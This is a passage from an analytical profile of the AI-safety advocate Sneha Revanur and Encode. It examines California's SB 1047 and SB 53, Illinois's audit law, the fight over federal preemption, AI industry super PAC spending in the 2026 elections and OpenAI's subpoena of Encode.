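Open-weight models were a harder problem for the bill's supporters. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and retrain it, even to remove its safeguards. The bill treated many of these modified copies as derivatives of the original and required the original developer to take reasonable care that they did not pose an unreasonable risk either. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also ran an AI start-up, warned in Fortune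 that the bill would hold back open-source development. One can answer that nobody should publish a model capable of helping to kill large numbers of people. But that would be a real restriction on how researchers share software, and comparing it to a seatbelt does not settle whether it is justified.

The fight also hardened opinions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on the Lawfare podcast that the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community.

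### AI 2030 and the advice to Kamala Harris

SB 1047 covered less than Revanur wanted. In May 2024, Encode published AI 2030, an agenda of nearly two dozen steps for governments and companies to take by the end of the decade. Revanur promoted the agenda, but it is Encode's document, written by a group of activists who were all 22 or younger. According to a news report that Encode reposted, the proposals include clear labels on AI-generated political ads, job retraining, a treaty against fully autonomous weapons and a global institute for AI safety. The signatories included former Irish president Mary Robinson and the scientist Gary Marcus.

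The agenda also called for mandatory independent audits to check whether AI systems treat people fairly across race, gender and economic status. Audits under SB 1047 would instead have checked whether a developer was complying with its safety duties. A company could pass one audit and fail the other, so Revanur's support for "audits" covers two rather different policies.

In *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, an interview about the agenda for the news site Semafor (Quach, 2024), Revanur said that companies were not doing enough to let people opt out of their algorithms and AI tools, and that small design changes could help users a great deal at little cost to profits. She considered a global AI body that included the United States, the European Union, China and India one of the agenda's central demands, but expected it to take years and meet plenty of resistance. Because she thinks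 the danger is urgent, that delay helps explain why Encode put so much work into a state bill.

In September 2024 she also gave advice to Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, in *UNBURDENED* (The Ink, 2024). The piece is best treated as an edited interview answer rather than an op-ed she signed, although it reads like an essay. The newsletter describes the series as interviews, says it asked Revanur for her views and puts its own name in the byline.

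Her advice there is about disinformation and corporate power. She feared that the same few companies would control the systems that create media content, the platforms that carry it and the algorithms that choose what people see. She wanted a Harris administration to back stronger competition policy and new antitrust legislation. She argued that Democrats had failed to stop technology companies from amassing power in the 2000s and 2010s and should not repeat the mistake. This remedy fits the social media comparison better than SB 1047 does because it addresses entrenched platforms directly.

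### SB 53, Illinois and doing things in order

On the day of the veto, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named Li and other experts to help develop rules for AI. Their report recommended transparency and whistleblower protections, which Revanur calls the "core bones" of SB 53, the next California bill that Encode co-sponsored. The report avoided liability, the most contentious subject, as the title of Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* indicates. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

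SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. It sets no standard for that risk management. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said developers only had to disclose "whether and how" they did it. Project Liberty put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends $100 million training one model.

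Illinois went further in 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Main requirements | Independent safety audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Testing, reasonable care to prevent critical harm, ability to shut down | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed September 2024 |
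| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None | In force since January 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar to SB 53, with audits added | Yearly from 2028 | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 |

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that SB 53 was probably the strongest bill that could have passed and won Newsom's signature at the time. She regrets the loss of third-party audits, which she considered "very central" to the original bill. She is proudest that the law covers models a company uses internally before releasing them. Employees can report risks from those models to the state through a secure channel, and she says Encode had to fight industry to keep this in the bill. Covering internal use matters because a company may use its most capable models long before outsiders can test them.

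She also concedes that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so requiring the plans changed little by itself. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank, made a similar point in Times of San Diego (2025), saying the biggest developers believed their existing documents largely met the law's requirements. Revanur thinks the real gain is that states are building the capacity to regulate and could act quickly if the federal government does not. That depends on hiring, and she admits that states often lack the experts and the information security to handle secrets from AI companies.

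Her interviewer asked whether a weak law might set a low standard for everyone else. Revanur answered that Illinois had just passed a law requiring audits, and that other states find it easier to act once one has taken the risk. The Illinois law shows that SB 53 didn't prevent a state from going further, but public concern about AI was growing anyway, so SB 53 may not have caused the stronger law.

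She similarly argues that SB 53 may have needed the failed SB 1047, because that bill built a coalition, got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models and led Newsom to convene the experts. The announcement on the day of the veto supports the last point. But she also accepts that SB 1047 may have made things worse by being "too aggressive too soon", and says even the word "liability" seems to be politically toxic. Both could be true if the bill made it easier to pass a modest law but harder to pass one that included liability.

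She now prefers laws that require all AI companies to do what a few already do voluntarily. She and George used the companies' promises in their op-ed to show that SB 1047 was reasonable, and she has since turned that argument into a strategy. Its advantages are that companies can't easily call their own practices impossible, and that a law stops them from quietly dropping a safeguard when a competitor gets ahead.

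The drawback of basing laws on what companies already do voluntarily is that companies get a large say in what the laws cover. They have little reason to volunteer to pay for the damage their models cause. When asked what would make stronger measures such as liability possible, Revanur said that many advocates expect a "warning shot", a damaging but recoverable event that creates the political will. She hopes there won't be one and that support can grow without it. But she now thinks politicians respond more to events than to good arguments, which leaves her closer than she would like to waiting for such an event.

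## Who should shape AI policy: companies, young people or a wider coalition?

If politicians respond more to events than to arguments, it matters who is ready to press them when an event comes. For years Revanur looked to young people to do this. She now works through a coalition in which young people are only one group, and she thinks the AI industry's money will buy less influence as voters start to take notice.

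### The case for youth

In 2021, at 16, Revanur said that her peers had risen up over climate and guns but not over "technology and algorithmic justice", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*. On May 1, 2023, ten youth organizations sent a letter she had spearheaded to congressional leaders and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The organizations asked for more young people on the boards that oversee and advise on AI, and for better technical knowledge in government. In a Politico article that Encode reposted, she complained that congressional offices nearly always sent her a staffer who handled judiciary or commerce matters, and said that state legislatures tended to be worse.

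Revanur argues that young people should have a say mainly because they will live longest with the results. "It's our generation that's going to inherit the impacts," she told TIME that year. Soon after the letter, she attended a discussion on AI that Vice President Kamala Harris hosted, and she saw it as the first time officials had treated young people as "critical stakeholders".

She also treats experience as a qualification, as she told the *Washington Post* in 2023. The next year, according to American Kahani's *AI With a Cause*, she told the same paper that, as someone about to vote for the first time, she was worried about disinformation and thought young people might be especially vulnerable to it. She told the *Bulletin* that older generations are less skeptical of technology because they are further from its "frontline impacts".

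The argument that young people should shape AI policy because they will inherit its effects works well for slow harms, such as surveillance that people gradually come to accept, but it weakens as the danger gets closer. If AI could help someone carry out a biological attack within a few years, a 70-year-old has nearly as much reason to worry as a 20-year-old. The younger person stands to lose more years of life, but that is a reason to want competent policy, whoever makes it. A student can tell officials from experience what it is like to have facial recognition cameras in a school hallway, but being young doesn't qualify anyone to test a model for weapons risk. The complaint about staffers supports hiring experts of any age.

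She was partly right about skepticism. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) brings together several surveys of Americans. In one from September 2025, 61% of adults under 30 said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 58% said it would make it harder to form meaningful relationships. Both figures were about 20 points higher than among people 65 and older. But in another survey, from February 2026, 14% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on society, only two points below the average for all ages. Older people are less worried about some particular harms, but they aren't enthusiastic about AI either.

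The surveys give less support to any claim that Revanur speaks for her generation. Stewart and Tanner name four areas of particular concern to Gen Z: losing the habit of thinking for oneself, jobs, human relationships and the environment. They say the list is not exhaustive and add other concerns, including privacy and democracy, but they do not include biological weapons or loss of control. About half of Gen Z say they use generative AI at least weekly. Revanur can fairly claim to share her peers' concerns about jobs, but on catastrophic risk she speaks as an informed young person rather than as their representative.

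*The Future According to Gen Z* (2026), a February podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, featured Revanur and Ava Smithing, advocacy director of the Young People's Alliance. The producers' description says that young people worry about jobs, thinking and energy use, but "most of all" about not getting a say in their future. The surveys support the first three worries. The ranking may partly reflect the choice of guests, who both work to get young people a say.

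### From volunteers to a coalition

Revanur no longer thinks that a large network of young volunteers is the best way to get that say. In 2026 she told 80,000 Hours that it had been exciting to get people to call their member of Congress, but that it was "really hard" to turn the efforts of unpaid high school and college students into political results. The drawbacks came to outweigh the benefits. In 2023 she had expected Encode to do more direct action because it had "youth on the ground", but it became a more professional lobbying organization.

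She also argued on principle that she could not credibly call herself the voice of the people, because the way people think about AI is "not monolithic whatsoever" and their views are often vague or half-formed. The same is true of young people. She would rather bring in groups that already have a position, such as mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, and let them speak for themselves.

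Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that a grassroots campaign might make better use of public anger about AI. There is now some evidence for that. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Encode itself began with a ballot measure. But neighbors can see a data center and object to it, and a yes-or-no vote suits that kind of dispute. It is much harder to imagine volunteers going door to door about incident reports from frontier developers. Revanur's choice looks reasonable for the laws Encode wants, though it leaves the largest source of public energy mostly to others.

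Revanur describes an odd coalition of religious and family-minded conservatives, bereaved parents, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who don't want their voices cloned, and AI safety groups. A colleague runs monthly calls that reach hundreds of allies. Qureshi worried that such different people could agree only on the lowest common denominator. Revanur replied that Encode has limits on what it will support, and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks its partners' child safety bills for threats to free speech. She also said that allies who trust Encode are less inclined to fight over every line of a bill, but admitted that it is a lot easier to unite people against something than for something.

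### The fight over federal preemption

The coalition's members united against federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject or bars states from passing them. Depending on its wording, such a law could cancel SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety law that Encode also helped pass. Revanur said in 2026 that this was Encode's third fight over the issue and that the coalition had held preemption off so far. She credits many groups for the work, and she thinks supporters of preemption lost partly because industry groups and the White House could not agree on what to offer in return for it.

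The argument for a single national rule is serious. A model works the same way in every state, so a developer that faces many different laws must either track them all or follow the strictest. In the second case, California's legislature ends up governing people who never voted for it. Protecting the country from biological attack is also more naturally a federal job, and Revanur concedes that states often lack the experts and information security for it. The usual complaint about the burden on start-ups is weaker against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers.

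Revanur wants a federal law that goes further than the California and Illinois laws and adequately funds the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. She objects to giving them up for something weaker, or for nothing. She also sees the state laws as leverage, because opponents of preemption have no reason to negotiate unless Congress offers more than they already have.

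A draft bill from June 2026 tested that position. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have put existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have been audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's fellow House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

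The draft went further than the states on audits, since California requires none and Illinois will require one a year. So the dispute can't be only about the strength of the federal standard. The freeze matters too, because it would have stopped states from responding to new dangers in how companies develop AI for three years. Revanur said that risks might be high enough within a year or two to call for much more aggressive measures, which would make three years a very long time to wait. A federal minimum that let states add more would suit her, but it would not give companies the uniform rule they want, so that conflict would remain even if everyone agreed on the audits.

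The state laws still stand as of early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase these laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

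The coalition would find it harder to agree on a response to a serious federal bill than to a bad one. A singer who wants protection from voice cloning has no particular reason to hold out for rules on models that companies use internally. Requests for information are easier to agree on, because no member has to give anything up to support them. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an ally of Encode, published a letter in which a cross-ideological coalition asked the White House to release its confidential framework for checking AI models before deployment.

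### Lobbyists and super PACs

Discussing industry lobbyists, Revanur told 80,000 Hours that advocates can map out the legislators, build relationships, make a sensible case and still "get clobbered by industry".

 The big technology companies' lobbyists have known lawmakers for five, ten or fifteen years, while Encode is a newcomer.

*Newsom vetoes landmark AI safety bill backed by Californians*, a 2024 Guardian opinion piece, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom to fight SB 1047. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto it, and a partner at the firm was the first to publish their letter. The three leading signatories had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry. That does not show that the money changed their minds, since Silicon Valley politicians would get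 donations from technology companies anyway. But the legislature had already passed the bill easily, so its opponents only had to persuade Newsom.

By 2026 the industry was also spending heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to such groups and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna (Sataua, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, 2026). Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First,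 which wants stronger safeguards.

Revanur was not very worried about the AI super PACs. She said Silicon Valley wrongly thinks money converts directly into political outcomes, and that spending works if the public already agrees with the spender or if nobody is following the issue. Her example of the second case was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose candidates won about 90% of their races in 2024. She said some of the same people were now repeating the plan with AI, which voters do care about, and that their super PACs looked more and more like "a paper tiger".

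The 2026 elections offer a rough test. These are some of the contests where AI money was at stake. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the source for the Colorado figures, and the rest come from Sataua.

| Race | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
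| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

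Leading the Future did not get to choose the next Congress. Graham's opponent used the spending against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". Voters were also paying attention, as Revanur's theory requires. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to run on this message, so it has an interest in a high count.

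But Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. A bad year for Republicans would explain many of these results even if AI had no effect. The networks also avoided a real test, since only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. If that is why the groups avoided contested races, their decision is better evidence for Revanur's position than their candidates' losses are.

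The Bores race is the hardest to interpret. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That may be true, but his loss could also discourage other state legislators from writing AI bills.

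The comparison with crypto holds up worst. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake has a high success rate largely because it gives to candidates who are going to win anyway. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It also failed in its biggest effort, in which the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Under Revanur's theory, this money should have worked unless voters had come to care much more about crypto in two years. White suggests that voters were reacting against heavy spending by the technology industry in general, which would save part of the theory. The crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where nearly two-thirds of their money went to winners. This also fits Revanur's view, since primaries usually get less attention.

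Even if Revanur is right about elections, that is only partly reassuring. By her own reasoning, money should have the most influence in negotiations over a bill's wording, because few voters follow them. Encode lost the third-party audits in SB 53 in such negotiations.

### The OpenAI subpoena

Encode itself clashed with OpenAI during those negotiations. In 2025 it had filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outside party, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Encode argued that the change conflicted with OpenAI's founding charter. It was also promoting SB 53. OpenAI no longer formally opposed the bill but, according to Revanur, was still lobbying against it.

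Late that summer, Calvin was having dinner with his wife at home when a sheriff's deputy served him with an OpenAI subpoena demanding evidence. OpenAI also served Encode at its corporate address. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that serving a general counsel individually is "very much nonstandard". She feared that OpenAI would get access to staff members' texts and that their conversations with legislators about the bill would leak. Calvin's public account drew 6 million views, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published a reply.

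OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation. Revanur acknowledged in a statement at the time that the company was concerned about collusion, presumably with Musk. The suspicion had some basis, since Encode had taken a position in Musk's lawsuit and Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, which Encode co-sponsored. Companies in litigation commonly ask who is behind the groups that join in. But Encode could agree with Musk without working for him, and OpenAI did not need access to Encode's discussions with legislators about SB 53 to ask about his involvement. The timing also made the subpoena burdensome, whatever OpenAI intended, because a small organization had to protect its communications just as the bill reached a critical stage.

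It is fair in itself to ask who funds Encode. Its known backers in 2023, chiefly the Omidyar Network, made it partly dependent on a technology fortune, though not an AI company's. This doesn't establish who funded it in 2025. Funding also matters more now that Encode has given up its volunteer network, because a small professional organization depends more on its donors and allies than one that has to keep hundreds of active members on its side.

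Revanur's statement was gentle. She said that OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standards it should hold itself to, but that its concerns about collusion were reasonable, that it wanted to be "a force for good" and that people criticized it disproportionately. She also called its success critical to "American dominance". Qureshi told her that the statement read as though OpenAI had intimidated her and she was trying to appease it.

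Revanur replied that she wanted the public to know about the incident without ruling out cooperation later. Encode would keep meeting OpenAI's lobbyists in Sacramento, Springfield, Albany and Washington. She thinks events have somewhat vindicated her, since relations have improved and OpenAI later supported the Illinois bill, which includes third-party audits.

Keeping a working relationship with OpenAI is a good reason for Revanur to be polite, but it doesn't explain why she had to praise the company's importance to American power or concede the main point in dispute, that its suspicion was reasonable. Her own explanation of OpenAI's change of position also gives only limited support to the gentle approach. She thinks it helped that Encode had acted as a good-faith critic, but she also credits OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities, and a realization inside the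 company that fighting all regulation was not working. Her advice was to "keep putting pressure" on such companies.
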